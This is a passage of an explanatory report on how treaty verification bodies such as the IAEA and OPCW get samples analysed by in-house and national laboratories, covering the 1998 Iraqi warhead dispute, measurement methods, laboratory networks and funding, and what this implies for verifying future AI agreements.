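# In-house laboratories and networks of national laboratories in treaty verification, and what they imply for AI agreements

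## Why treaty bodies analyse evidence, and who can do it for them

Treaty verification means checking whether states do what they promised in an arms-control agreement. Much of this work consists of comparing what a state declares about its materials and plants with what inspectors find when they visit. An inspector cannot tell by looking whether a scrap of metal once held nerve agent, or how far a plant enriched its uranium, but a chemist with a good sample often can. Treaty bodies therefore need laboratories. States own most of the laboratories that can do this analysis, so someone has to decide which ones to use and why others should trust their results.

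### The Iraqi warheads of 1998

In 1998 the choice of laboratory became a diplomatic dispute. That spring, inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created in 1991 to oversee Iraq's disarmament, took samples from the remains of 45 missile warheads that Iraq had blown up on its own and buried in the desert. Iraq said that 25 of them had held biological agents and the other 20 a mixture of two alcohols, and that it had never loaded the nerve agent VX into any weapon. A US Army laboratory tested samples from 46 fragments and found that some carried the chemicals that VX leaves behind when it breaks down. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), which UNSCOM's chairman Richard Butler sent to the Security Council, reports that experts he sent to Baghdad in July judged the result valid. The Iraqi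 side replied that it "could not accept the results".

Iraq had a lot to lose, since UN sanctions would stay until UNSCOM certified that the country had disarmed. *Iraq* (1998), an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reports that Iraq demanded tests outside the United States and argued that the Americans had rigged theirs. Yet a year earlier, Iraq had accepted as proof the same laboratory's analysis of equipment and soil from places where it admitted making and dumping VX. Those results supported Iraq's own account.

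UNSCOM then turned to laboratories in France and Switzerland. The Swiss laboratory found no trace of chemical weapons. The French laboratory found a breakdown product of a nerve agent in one sample, but said it might have come from a detergent. The US laboratory tested a second batch and found no chemical-weapon residue. All three found the remains of a decontamination compound, which was hard to reconcile with Iraq's claim that these warheads had held only alcohols. In October, a panel that included twenty-one experts from seven countries, among them Russia and China, agreed unanimously that the data from all three laboratories were valid and that the VX residues conflicted with Iraq's declarations.

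These results were less conclusive than they might seem. The Americans had never sampled most of the fragments that went to France and Switzerland, so a clean result from those fragments could not refute a positive one from the first batch. The later samples also contained unidentified compounds that were absent from the first batch, and the experts had no obvious explanation. People who suspected the Americans of cheating, or Iraq of cleaning the metal in the meantime, could continue to do so.

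### The bodies that have to convince other states

UNSCOM was a temporary commission that answered to the Security Council. Under a permanent treaty, the job falls to a verification secretariat, the treaty body's standing staff, who inspect, analyse and report to the member states. A secretariat cannot punish a state that cheats. The members decide how to respond, so the effect of a finding depends largely on how much they believe it.

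Two secretariats have by far the most experience with samples. One, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are known as safeguards, and 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors take samples of nuclear material to check a state's accounts of that material. They also take environmental samples, which are cloth swipes that pick up traces of nuclear material, to look for activities the state has not declared.

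The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the equivalent job for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a primer for student delegates, OPCW staff assess states' declarations, inspect military and industrial sites and investigate alleged attacks. The OPCW uses "environmental sample" to mean soil, water, wipes and similar matter.

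### Three ways to get a sample tested

A treaty body can have an in-house laboratory, which it owns and runs with its own staff. One example is the IAEA's Safeguards Analytical Laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. When the IAEA opened a new building there in 2013, it said it had kept its own laboratories for five decades to ensure that impartial analysis was available on time.

A treaty body can also keep a standing network of national laboratories, each of which belongs to or answers to one member state. The OPCW's designated laboratories are the clearest example. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state may apply, and the OPCW approves those that pass its tests. When a real sample arrives, the OPCW picks from a list of laboratories it has already examined.

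A treaty body can instead wait for a case and then look for a laboratory, as UNSCOM did with the warheads. This costs nothing until a case arises, but the parties then argue about the choice of laboratory when they already know which answer they want. UNSCOM reduced this problem by relying on the existing system of laboratory accreditation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tony Lloyd, a British foreign office minister, told Parliament in July 1998 that the American laboratory was accredited under the Convention and that UNSCOM was arranging further tests at other accredited laboratories in France and Switzerland (Hansard, the official record, 1998).

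In practice, the IAEA and the OPCW both use their own laboratories alongside outside ones. The IAEA also has a network of laboratories, and the OPCW's laboratory prepares samples and sends them to designated laboratories.

### What a laboratory has to offer

A laboratory is useful to a secretariat if it gets the right answer, reports the answer it got, keeps the work confidential and finishes in time for the result to matter. A laboratory can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so it is important to know whether an objection concerns competence, honesty, confidentiality or speed.

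Competence is the quality that depends least on whether a state owns the laboratory. An examiner can test any laboratory by sending it samples of known content and checking whether the staff identify them. If anything, having a rich state as owner helps, because the OPCW expects specialised infrastructure and long-term investment, which a treaty body on a tight budget may struggle to fund. In June 2007 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told its governing board that the agency could not consistently analyse environmental samples itself, partly because one instrument was 28 years old and unreliable (*Summary of the Director General’s Comments*, 2007).

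Honesty is much harder to test. Staff who do well on prepared samples have shown their skill when their government does not care about the answer, which is weak evidence of what they would report if it did. In 1998 Iraq accused the Americans of inventing a finding, while a press report alleged that French experts had detected VX and that France had withheld the result to help Iraq escape sanctions. A French official denied this, according to AP's *France asks for U.N. meeting on Iraqi warheads*. Neither accusation proves dishonesty, and the October panel accepted both countries' data, but the accusations were easy to believe because both governments had a position on Iraq. By September a Pentagon spokesman was saying publicly that the United States stood behind its laboratory's findings (DoD 1998), so any correction by the laboratory would also have embarrassed the government.

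In the same 2007 speech, ElBaradei said that the IAEA's failing equipment forced it to rely on "a very small number of external laboratories", which called the independence of the whole verification system into question. He was asking for money at the time, and a US official told *Arms Control Today* that the urgency of his case was "not proven". But his point about independence doesn't depend on the case for more funding. If only two or three outside laboratories can do a certain analysis, their owners could in principle influence what the agency knows.

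A secretariat that owns its laboratory can also come under suspicion. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, reported that UNSCOM kept samples of VX in Baghdad and that Russian officials hinted its personnel might have used them to fabricate evidence against Iraq. An in-house laboratory removes the suspicion that one particular government controls the result, but states may still suspect that the secretariat is biased or that some member state has captured it.

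Both samples and results need to be kept confidential. A sample may reveal industrial or military secrets that the inspected state does not want a rival's scientists to learn. A government that learns the result early can leak it or prepare its diplomatic response. According to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, the US Army laboratory finished its confidential report on the warheads on 10 June 1998, and the Security Council first read of the findings in a newspaper, before Butler's closed-door briefing. The OPCW now binds its designated laboratories with strict confidentiality agreements and does not disclose which of them worked on a given case. Keeping their names secret probably also protects the laboratories from outside pressure.

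The owner of a laboratory can influence how fast it works, because the owner decides what it buys, whom it hires and whose samples go first. The IAEA can reduce delays in its own laboratories by spending money on them. After it modernised them, the time for plutonium analysis fell from 55 days to 35, the IAEA reported. To reduce delays elsewhere, it has to ask the outside laboratories for help. Its own laboratory can handle no more than a fifth of its environmental samples, and inspectors now collect about 600 a year, twice as many as a decade earlier. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, report that an average sample takes a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the outside laboratories cannot take more. One of these, at the University of Western Australia, has agreed to increase its contribution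 from 20 samples a year to 40, Microscopy Australia reports. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists more network capacity for environmental samples among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support.

A body that starts looking for laboratories only when a case arises will usually be slower still. UNSCOM took fresh samples from the warheads on 14 July 1998 and did not expect full results before September, according to Hansard (1998). The experts delivered their joint verdict on 23 October, more than four months after the first American result.

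### Precautions, and where the argument goes next

A secretariat can reduce these worries through its procedures, starting with chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held a sample from collection to result. Together with seals, this record lets a doubter check that nobody swapped the material or added anything to it.

A split sample is one sample that the secretariat divides into portions for different laboratories to analyse separately. If the three laboratories in 1998 had all analysed portions of the same samples, any disagreement would probably have come from the laboratories. Because they did not, it could also have come from differences between the fragments.

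In blind analysis, the analysts do not know where a sample came from or whether it is a control. The secretariat includes controls, whose contents it already knows, to check the analysts' work. An analyst who wanted to distort a result would not know which one to distort. The IAEA delivers samples to its own laboratory in anonymous, bar-coded containers to protect confidentiality, and this also blinds the analysts.

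Accreditation means that an outside body has confirmed that an organisation meets a published standard. For laboratories, that standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which sets general requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation (ISO/IEC, 2017). For organisations that run proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse prepared samples and are graded, it is ISO/IEC 17043 (current edition ISO/IEC, 2023). The OPCW relies on both standards, and uses its proficiency test grades to decide which laboratories keep their designation.

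None of this obliges a state to accept a finding. In February 2025 a drone carrying two grenades came down near the Ukrainian village of Mariivka, close to the front line. Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting the grenades, soil and plants, then handed them to an OPCW team, which checked the seals and paperwork. The OPCW's laboratory prepared two sets of sample portions, and two designated laboratories independently found the tear gas CS, which the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) concluded that the chain of custody had held.

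This and the OPCW's other visits to Ukraine did not persuade Russia's envoy to the organisation, Vladimir Tarabrin. In September 2026 he questioned the visiting experts' honesty and impartiality and called their reporting full of inconsistencies, as Balakirev (2026) reported for Russian state television in *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине*. In November, after a Ukrainian investigation had blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024, he claimed that a 79-page report on the case rested on a fabricated social media post. Thirty-five countries and the European Union welcomed the report, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Iraq had criticised the laboratory in 1998, whereas Russia's complaints here concern the people and documents around the samples, which is roughly what one would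 expect when the laboratory work is hard to fault. The accused state still denies everything, but it has to persuade the other members, and in this case many of them sided with the report.

### The same question for AI

States have begun to discuss agreements that would limit the most advanced AI systems. No international body exists to verify such an agreement. If one were created, it would have evidence to test, as existing treaty bodies do.

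An AI agreement might limit compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Analysts measure its use in operations, or FLOP. The agreement might instead limit what a model can do, such as help someone make a weapon. Checking that requires model evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities and behaviour. Either way, somebody has to examine records, run tests and report a result that one government may dislike. AI companies and a few government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have most of the skills and hardware for this work. A state that doubted a rival's institute, sincerely or not, would be in much the same position as Iraq was with the US Army's chemists.

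The precautions carry over unevenly to AI models. A secretariat can divide a soil sample only so many times, whereas it could give any number of evaluators an identical copy of a model. But each laboratory that received a copy would hold the model itself, which is what its owner most wants to protect, while a laboratory that analyses a swipe from a uranium plant holds only traces of material.

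## The IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf

The IAEA has two safeguards laboratories at Seibersdorf. The Nuclear Material Laboratory measures uranium and plutonium samples, usually of a few grams, and the Environmental Sample Laboratory examines swipe samples.

A state could cheat by taking material out of a plant that inspectors already visit and falsifying the accounts to cover the loss, or by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium in secret. A chemist can expose false accounts by measuring very precisely how much plutonium a container holds. This precision is little help in detecting secret work, because the difficulty there is finding a few stray particles.

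According to IAEA figures, inspectors collected 565 samples of nuclear material in 2023 and slightly more environmental samples. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports a combined total of nearly 1,000 for 2025.

### Taking a sample and shipping it

Inspectors can learn a good deal without taking samples. A hand-held detector can pick up uranium's gamma rays through the wall of a steel cylinder, and the inspector uses them to estimate the enrichment. This is the share of uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that sustains a chain reaction. The estimate is rough. For low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, one such detector has an uncertainty of 6.7%, against 0.07% for a mass spectrometer in a laboratory. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties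 in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives both figures in its list of the precision that plant laboratories and inspectors should normally be able to achieve.

Inspectors therefore take samples as well. The recommended amount is one pellet of uranium fuel, 10 to 20 grams of uranium oxide powder, or two one-gram portions of plutonium oxide. A sample is useful only if it resembles the rest of the batch. Sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 0.07% for fuel pellets, which are very uniform, but 10% for dirty scrap, the impure leftovers of fuel production. Skilled laboratory work cannot reduce that uncertainty. Laboratory staff train the inspectors to take representative samples, according to an IAEA fact sheet (2012).

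The samples then travel to Seibersdorf in their anonymous containers, with a list of the measurements that the chemists should make.

### Counting atoms with a spike

Plutonium is dangerous to inhale, so chemists handle it in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall. According to an IAEA description from the 1970s, the plutonium laboratory at Seibersdorf had two chains of six boxes, and each box was used for one step, such as weighing, dissolving or purifying. Spent fuel gives off too much radiation to handle with gloves, so staff work on it with mechanical arms from outside a hot cell, a heavily shielded chamber.

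Isotope dilution mass spectrometry is one of the most precise ways to measure how much uranium or plutonium a sample contains. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by releasing some marked fish and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

The chemist weighs and dissolves the sample, then adds a "spike", a precisely known quantity of an isotope that the sample contains little or none of. If the spike is one billion atoms of uranium-233, and the instrument later counts five atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-233, the sample must have held five billion atoms of uranium-238. Real samples hold far more atoms, but the arithmetic is the same. Once the spike has mixed in completely, the chemist can lose half the solution without spoiling the result, because both isotopes are lost in the same proportion.

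ISO's *Nuclear fuel technology*, a standard for applying the method to spent fuel, describes the remaining steps. The chemist converts the spike and the sample to the same chemical form, purifies the uranium and plutonium, and puts a tiny amount on a metal filament. The instrument heats the filament until atoms leave it with an electric charge. A magnet bends the paths of light atoms more than those of heavy ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately. One measurement gives both the amount of uranium and its enrichment.

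The result can be no more accurate than the chemist's knowledge of the spike. Every dilution also adds a little error, so safeguards laboratories use "large size" spikes, which they can mix with a sample without diluting either.

### Comparing the result with the declaration

The plant's operator has already measured the same batch and declared a figure, and the two results will never agree exactly. IAEA evaluators need to know how much the results can differ through measurement error alone.

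The target values provide a yardstick. For isotope dilution in a glove box, with an undiluted sample and spike, the target uncertainty is 0.18% for both uranium and plutonium. This combines a random error of 0.15%, which varies from one measurement to the next, with a systematic error of 0.10%, which pushes a whole series of measurements in the same direction. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

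√(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.18%

If the operator and the IAEA both meet the target, the uncertainty of the difference between them is:

√(0.18² + 0.18²) = 0.25%

A common rule is to flag any difference greater than three times this combined uncertainty, or 0.76% here. If the errors follow a bell curve, honest measurements will differ by more than that about once in 370 comparisons.

Suppose an operator declares that a can of plutonium oxide is 88.0% plutonium by weight. If Seibersdorf measures 87.5%, the difference is 0.57% of the declared value, and the declaration passes. If it measures 87.2%, the difference is 0.91%, and evaluators have a discrepancy to look into. If each side took its own sample, sampling adds another 0.1% to each uncertainty and raises the limit to 0.87%, which the 0.91% difference would still exceed.

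The limit depends a good deal on the working conditions, even when both sides use the same method:

| Conditions | Target uncertainty for each side | Difference that raises a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Glove box, undiluted | 0.18% | 0.76% |
| Glove box, diluted | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| Hot cell, undiluted | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| Hot cell, diluted | 0.42% | 1.8% |

For dirty scrap the 10% sampling uncertainty swamps everything else, and two separate samples could differ by more than 40% without raising a flag.

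A flagged result may have an innocent cause, such as swapped vials or powder that absorbed moisture on the way. But a thief could also stay just under the limit by taking a little from every can, so evaluators look at totals too. Over 100 similar cans, the random errors mostly cancel while the systematic errors remain, and the limit for the average difference falls from 0.76% to 0.43%. At a plant that handled a tonne of plutonium, 0.43% would still be more than 4 kilograms, about half of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Laboratories alone cannot rule out a loss of that size, and the IAEA also relies on seals and surveillance cameras to show whether anyone has moved material.

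The IAEA's method for setting the target values is a strength of the system, because specialists from rival states agree on the normal size of an error before anyone has a particular result to defend. The IAEA's analysts start from more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors, and outside specialists then review the estimates. China, Russia and the United States were among the states that supported the latest revision. In the dispute over the Iraqi warheads, by contrast, experts had to explain the differences between laboratories after everyone knew what was at stake.

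### Why nearly all of this work stays in-house

Outside laboratories do most of the IAEA's swipe analysis, but Seibersdorf handles nearly all of the nuclear material samples. The simplest explanation is that Seibersdorf has enough capacity for them. Its laboratories received about 600 nuclear material samples a year in 2012, and a new building has since raised capacity by more than half. Inspectors collected slightly fewer than 600 such samples in 2023, so the laboratories should have capacity to spare.

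The work also suits a single laboratory. Samples arrive in fairly predictable numbers and the methods are well established, whereas a search for particles can occupy a scarce and expensive machine for a long time. Sending plutonium to another country would mean a further hazardous shipment. The measurements are also used to check a government's own accounts of its nuclear material, and a state that had to explain a discrepancy would find it easier to dismiss a figure from a rival's laboratory than one from the IAEA's.

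### Measuring without shipping

Some plants produce so many samples, or such radioactive ones, that it makes sense to put a laboratory on site. The IAEA and Japan jointly run an On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho in northern Japan, at a plant built to extract plutonium from spent fuel. In 2012 the laboratory analysed about 80 samples a year, and the IAEA expected it to handle 350 if the plant ever ran at full capacity. It still needs specialists. *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* (2026), an IAEA job advertisement, describes a post there that involves dissolving samples, separating the chemicals and running isotope dilution, partly in hot cells.

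The European Commission has a similar laboratory inside the La Hague reprocessing plant in France. Its energy department owns the laboratory, and scientists from the Commission's Joint Research Centre run it for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The Centre says that having the laboratory on site avoids costly and complicated transport.

An on-site laboratory is faster but somewhat less independent. At Rokkasho, scientists from the inspected state work beside the IAEA's staff, and everyone knows where the samples come from, so anonymous containers would be pointless. The IAEA could guard against interference and keep most of the savings by sending some duplicate samples to Seibersdorf.

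For uranium, inspectors can also use COMPUCEA (Combined Procedure for Uranium Concentration and Enrichment Assay), a small portable laboratory that staff can set up at a plant. They dissolve about 5 grams of material in nitric acid and shine X-rays through the solution. Uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a certain energy, and staff calculate the concentration from the size of this jump. Detectors then count the gamma rays from uranium-235 to find the enrichment. Staff repeat each measurement three times, which takes 50 minutes for the X-rays and 100 minutes for the gamma rays.

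Specialists from the Joint Research Centre use COMPUCEA at fuel factories in Västerås, Sweden, and Juzbado, Spain, when inspectors check the stock. The IAEA also uses it on uranium hexafluoride from enrichment plants, where quick results are valuable because highly enriched uranium could be a sign of weapons work. But the 2022 target values did not yet include a figure for highly enriched uranium measured by this method.

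The equipment is good but less accurate than the best laboratory methods. For uranium in fuel pellets, COMPUCEA's target uncertainty is 0.22%. The target for gravimetry, in which a laboratory converts the uranium to a pure oxide and weighs it, is 0.07%. When the operator uses gravimetry, a difference of about 0.70% is flagged if the inspectors use COMPUCEA, compared with 0.30% if they also use gravimetry. Inspectors who then choose COMPUCEA to avoid shipping samples get a result while they are still at the plant, but their test is less than half as sensitive.

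### Finding one particle on a swipe

The Environmental Sample Laboratory works with far less material, sometimes less than a billionth of a gram. Plants that process uranium shed dust no matter how carefully people clean them. The particles are typically a few thousandths of a millimetre across or smaller, according to the Swedish Museum of Natural History, which develops ways to measure them. Each particle keeps the enrichment the uranium had when it escaped.

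IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send these swipes to Seibersdorf. Staff there screen every swipe, then split the detailed analysis with outside laboratories. They work in clean rooms because a particle from another sample could look like evidence of a secret nuclear programme.

Analysts can dissolve the whole swipe and measure everything on it together. The IAEA explains that this bulk analysis is more sensitive but yields an average. Suppose a swipe carries 10,000 particles of equal size at 4% enrichment, which is normal for reactor fuel, and one at 60%, which no ordinary power station needs. The average enrichment would be 4.006%, so the 60% particle would go unnoticed.

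Analysts find that particle with large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometry (LG-SIMS). In *Nuclear safeguards applications using LG-SIMS with automated screening capabilities*, Peres, Hedberg and colleagues call secondary ion mass spectrometry the only technique that can both locate the particles and measure the isotopes in a single particle.

The analyst transfers dust from the cloth to a small flat disc and puts the disc in the machine's vacuum chamber. A beam of charged atoms, or ions, sweeps across the disc and knocks atoms off whatever it hits. Some of these atoms come off charged, and a magnet sorts these "secondary" ions by mass. "Large geometry" refers to the machine's size. The longer path through a bigger magnet separates uranium from molecules of almost the same weight that might be misidentified as uranium in a smaller machine. More of the ions also reach the detectors.

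*Latest improvements in isotopic uranium particle analysis* describes the two stages of the search. First, the machine automatically maps the uranium particles and roughly measures their enrichment. The analyst then picks out the interesting ones, narrows the beam to one particle at a time and measures its isotopes much more accurately, including rarer ones such as uranium-236, which forms in reactors and hardly exists in nature.

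The automatic sweep can give false results when particles lie close together. If the beam strikes one particle enriched to 4% and another enriched to 60%, the machine may record a single particle at an enrichment in between, which no particle on the swipe has. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (2025) proposes a partial solution. Researchers combined the spectrometer with a tool for moving single particles under an electron microscope, and the spectrometer could then measure the particles accurately overnight, unattended.

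Particle analysis has had serious diplomatic consequences. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three undeclared sites in Iran that inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. A particle shows that processed uranium was present, but not who brought it or when. Scientists are developing ways to date particles. Uranium slowly decays into other elements, so the amount of these in a particle shows how long ago the uranium was last purified. In *Advances in Age-Dating of Individual Uranium Particles*, Szakal, Simons and colleagues (2019) dated single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and the results compared well with their model's predictions. The IAEA's own laboratory is also developing the technique.

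### Rebuilding the laboratories with donated money

When ElBaradei warned the IAEA's board in 2007 that failing equipment threatened the agency's independence, the nuclear material laboratory was about three decades old. Two years later the IAEA began a project called Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services, or ECAS. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016), a paper by four IAEA staff, describes it as the largest capital investment in the agency's history. Builders finished an extension for the new particle spectrometer in 2011 and the new Nuclear Material Laboratory in 2013. A new security gate and more offices followed in 2015. Staff moved over two years without interrupting the analysis of samples.

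The IAEA reported that the project took 20 days off plutonium analysis and cut the time for uranium from 20 days to 15. The number of particles that analysts could examine in each environmental sample rose from 5,000 to 60,000. This increase matters more for finding rare particles than for accuracy, the benefit the agency cited. If one particle in 20,000 is highly enriched, a random selection of 5,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one such particle, while a selection of 60,000 has a 95% chance.

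ECAS cost €77.16 million, of which 18 member states gave €56.08 million voluntarily. The regular budget, to which every member must contribute, paid for little more than a quarter. This reliance on donors is in tension with the main advantage of an in-house laboratory, which is that no single government controls it.

A donor probably could not use its money to change a particular result, because the chemists do not know which country most samples come from and a government cannot take back a building after paying for it. Donors have more influence over what the laboratories are able to do, and using that influence would not require anyone to falsify results. For example, a government that cared about secret enrichment but not about plutonium accounting could buy a particle spectrometer but not pay to replace the glove boxes as they age.

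That influence returns whenever equipment needs replacing. In January 2026 the IAEA sought outside support for, among other things, replacing critical instruments on time, improving quality checks for particle analysis, and gaining the ability to date particles. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides €6.0 million for capital investment across the agency in 2026 and leaves another €28.2 million of capital needs for donors to cover. At that rate, the agency would need almost 13 years to pay for another ECAS, even if it bought nothing else.

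Compulsory contributions don't remove the problem, because governments also decide how large the regular budget is and when to pay their share. They froze the budget for 2026, with €171.4 million for nuclear verification, although the agency had asked for an increase to match rising prices. In 2023, late payments caused what the IAEA called unprecedented cash problems. Still, members are obliged to pay their share, while donors can stop giving.

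Having many donors lets the agency manage without any one of them and makes it harder for an inspected state to claim that its enemies built the laboratory. The IAEA raised money from 52 states to modernise its other laboratories at Seibersdorf, which work on subjects such as food and health. That was almost three times as many states as for ECAS.

Refusing the donations would probably have made the IAEA less independent. It would have had to keep its old equipment or send more samples to outside laboratories, and *Accomplishing the Mission* (Kuno, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) points out that member states pay for those too. A government that pays for a spectrometer at Seibersdorf hands it over to the IAEA's staff, but it chooses the staff of its own national laboratory.

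## The IAEA's network of national laboratories

The IAEA has to send at least four out of five of its environmental samples to laboratories it does not own, which it has tested and approved as members of its Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL). Most are government laboratories, and a few belong to organisations that design nuclear weapons. A state under suspicion may wonder why it should trust them. The IAEA's main answer is that the laboratories don't know whose samples they are analysing.

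### From the sampling kit to the evaluator

*Life cycle of a sample*, an IAEA infographic by Wagman, follows a swipe sample through the whole process. An inspector brings a packaged kit of cotton cloths, plastic bags and paperwork. Some of the cloths are for a check before the inspection, which can show whether the inspector was already carrying traces of uranium. At the site, the inspector wipes a cloth over a surface and puts it in its own bag. All the bags and the paperwork go into a larger bag, which the inspector delivers to the IAEA's laboratories by hand or sends by secure transport.

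Staff there check the swipes for radioactivity and replace each sample's identity with a code. The agency's coordinators then choose a laboratory for each swipe, arrange the shipping and track every sample until the results come back. Because a kit holds several cloths, the coordinators can send cloths from the same place to more than one laboratory.

The laboratory measures the uranium and plutonium isotopes or, if the IAEA asks, examines the shape and chemistry of particles. It uploads the figures to a secure database in a format the agency has set. According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, the IAEA's own evaluators then compare the figures with nearly 30 years of earlier results and with computer models of what enrichment plants and reactors produce. A separate group for each state then considers the evaluators' report alongside everything else the agency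 knows about that state.

A national laboratory knows what it found on the swipe cloth and what kind of analysis the IAEA wanted. The label does not identify the country or building the swipe came from, so the laboratory cannot check the result against what the state declared. IAEA staff take the samples, code them, choose the laboratories and decide what the results mean.

However, the code cannot hide what is on the cloth. An analyst who finds highly enriched uranium knows that it did not come from an ordinary power station, and news reports about a recent inspection may suggest which site was sampled. An analyst who guessed correctly could leave an incriminating particle out of the results. A second laboratory might find a similar particle on another cloth, but two cloths from the same room need not carry the same dust. As with the Iraqi warhead fragments, the disagreement would therefore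 not prove that a laboratory had withheld a result.

The laboratory's government may also see the results early. *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* (2008), a conference paper from an American national laboratory, describes results going into a database run by the US part of the network before the IAEA reviews them. If that is still the practice, the US government could know that one of its laboratories has found something remarkable, though it would not officially know where the sample came from.

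### Who belongs to the network

In August 2025 the IAEA counted 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the laboratories is in Africa or the Middle East, where several of the agency's hardest cases have arisen.

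Only 16 of these laboratories handle swipes, according to Wagman. The others analyse nuclear material or heavy water, or make the reference materials that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. Ten of the 16 outside laboratories that the IAEA listed for environmental samples in 2022 were in the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including five in the United States. Only nine of the 16 could search a swipe for individual particles.

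One of the nine belongs to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, and another to the US Air Force. Weapons programmes need people who can measure tiny amounts of uranium and plutonium, and few other employers do, so much of the world's skill in detecting secret weapons work is in countries that have nuclear weapons.

The mix of countries in the network gives some protection against false findings. China and Russia both have laboratories that can analyse particles, so the IAEA can send swipe cloths from one site to laboratories in countries whose governments rarely agree. A state that wanted to dismiss matching results from an American and a Russian laboratory would have to explain why both had made the same false finding.

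### Who pays, and how a laboratory gets in

The UK government pays for two laboratories to routinely analyse inspection samples for the IAEA. Its *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021–2024* lists this work among contributions worth over £5 million across more than 35 tasks. The laboratories are the Atomic Weapons Establishment and one belonging to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL), which manages the whole programme for the government. UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026) describes the sample analysis as "an independent forensic service for the nuclear world".

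UKNNL is independent of the inspected state, but less so of the British government. In August 2026 the government gave it a new contract, worth £10.5 million over three and a half years. The work includes supporting the IAEA and helping the government form its own policy on safeguards and non-proliferation (UKNNL, 2026). A hostile government might cite this contract to question the laboratory's independence, even if nobody suspects its chemists of cheating.

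National funding spares the IAEA a large expense, but the agency would like that funding to be more reliable. In January 2026 the IAEA described an initiative to persuade donors to commit to sustained funding for particular areas, such as laboratories.

To join the network, a laboratory has to show that it can do a particular kind of analysis. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by the Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina, lists five areas of qualification, including environmental samples and nuclear material. A laboratory must qualify separately in each area.

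Savannah River's entry shows how a laboratory joins the network. The IAEA sent it test materials in 2015 and 2016, and Savannah River's staff measured the uranium and plutonium isotopes. The head of the IAEA's Nuclear Material Laboratory then visited in August 2016 to examine how Savannah River controlled the quality of its measurements. The US Department of Energy's *IAEA Appoints EM Lab to Worldwide Network* (2017) announced Savannah River's membership the following February.

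That was about two years after the first exercises, for a laboratory that had been doing this sort of work since the 1950s. Balsley and colleagues put the usual time at two to five years. One of Savannah River's directors expected the IAEA's approval to help attract other customers, which also gives the laboratory a reason not to lose that approval through bad work.

### Too many swipes for too few laboratories

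The network's shortage of capacity is the main reason an average swipe now takes a month longer to process than in 2019. If Seibersdorf handles a fifth of the roughly 600 swipes collected each year, the outside laboratories have to analyse about 480.

Balsley and colleagues describe two remedies: getting more work out of existing members and recruiting new ones. The University of Western Australia's extra 20 samples a year are an example of the first, but they cover only a fifteenth of the roughly 300 added over the past decade. Microscopy Australia, which runs the facility, quotes an IAEA letter thanking the university for the increase and for nine years of work since it qualified in 2012, so the letter must date from about 2021. The delay persisted in 2024 despite the increase.

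Recruitment has been slow. In 2022 the IAEA planned to qualify up to three new laboratories for environmental samples within two years. The whole network grew from 24 outside laboratories in 2022 to 25 in 2024 and 26 in 2025, as Canada and the Czech Republic joined. This increase may not have shortened the queue much, because the Canadian candidate in 2022 was applying to analyse nuclear material, and the IAEA said at the time that it needed no more capacity for that.

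Candidates are scarce because a government has to buy a machine that costs millions, build a clean room around it and keep trained staff available for years before the first real sample arrives. Some of any new money will also have to go towards replacing ageing instruments, which maintains existing capacity rather than adding to it.

The agency can presumably move an urgent swipe to the front of the queue, and a month's delay matters little for a routine one. The limited choice of laboratories is a more serious problem. Only nine outside laboratories can search for particles, and all of them are busy, so the IAEA will find it harder to avoid a laboratory whose government is involved in a dispute, or to get a second opinion from another.

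### Checking the laboratories

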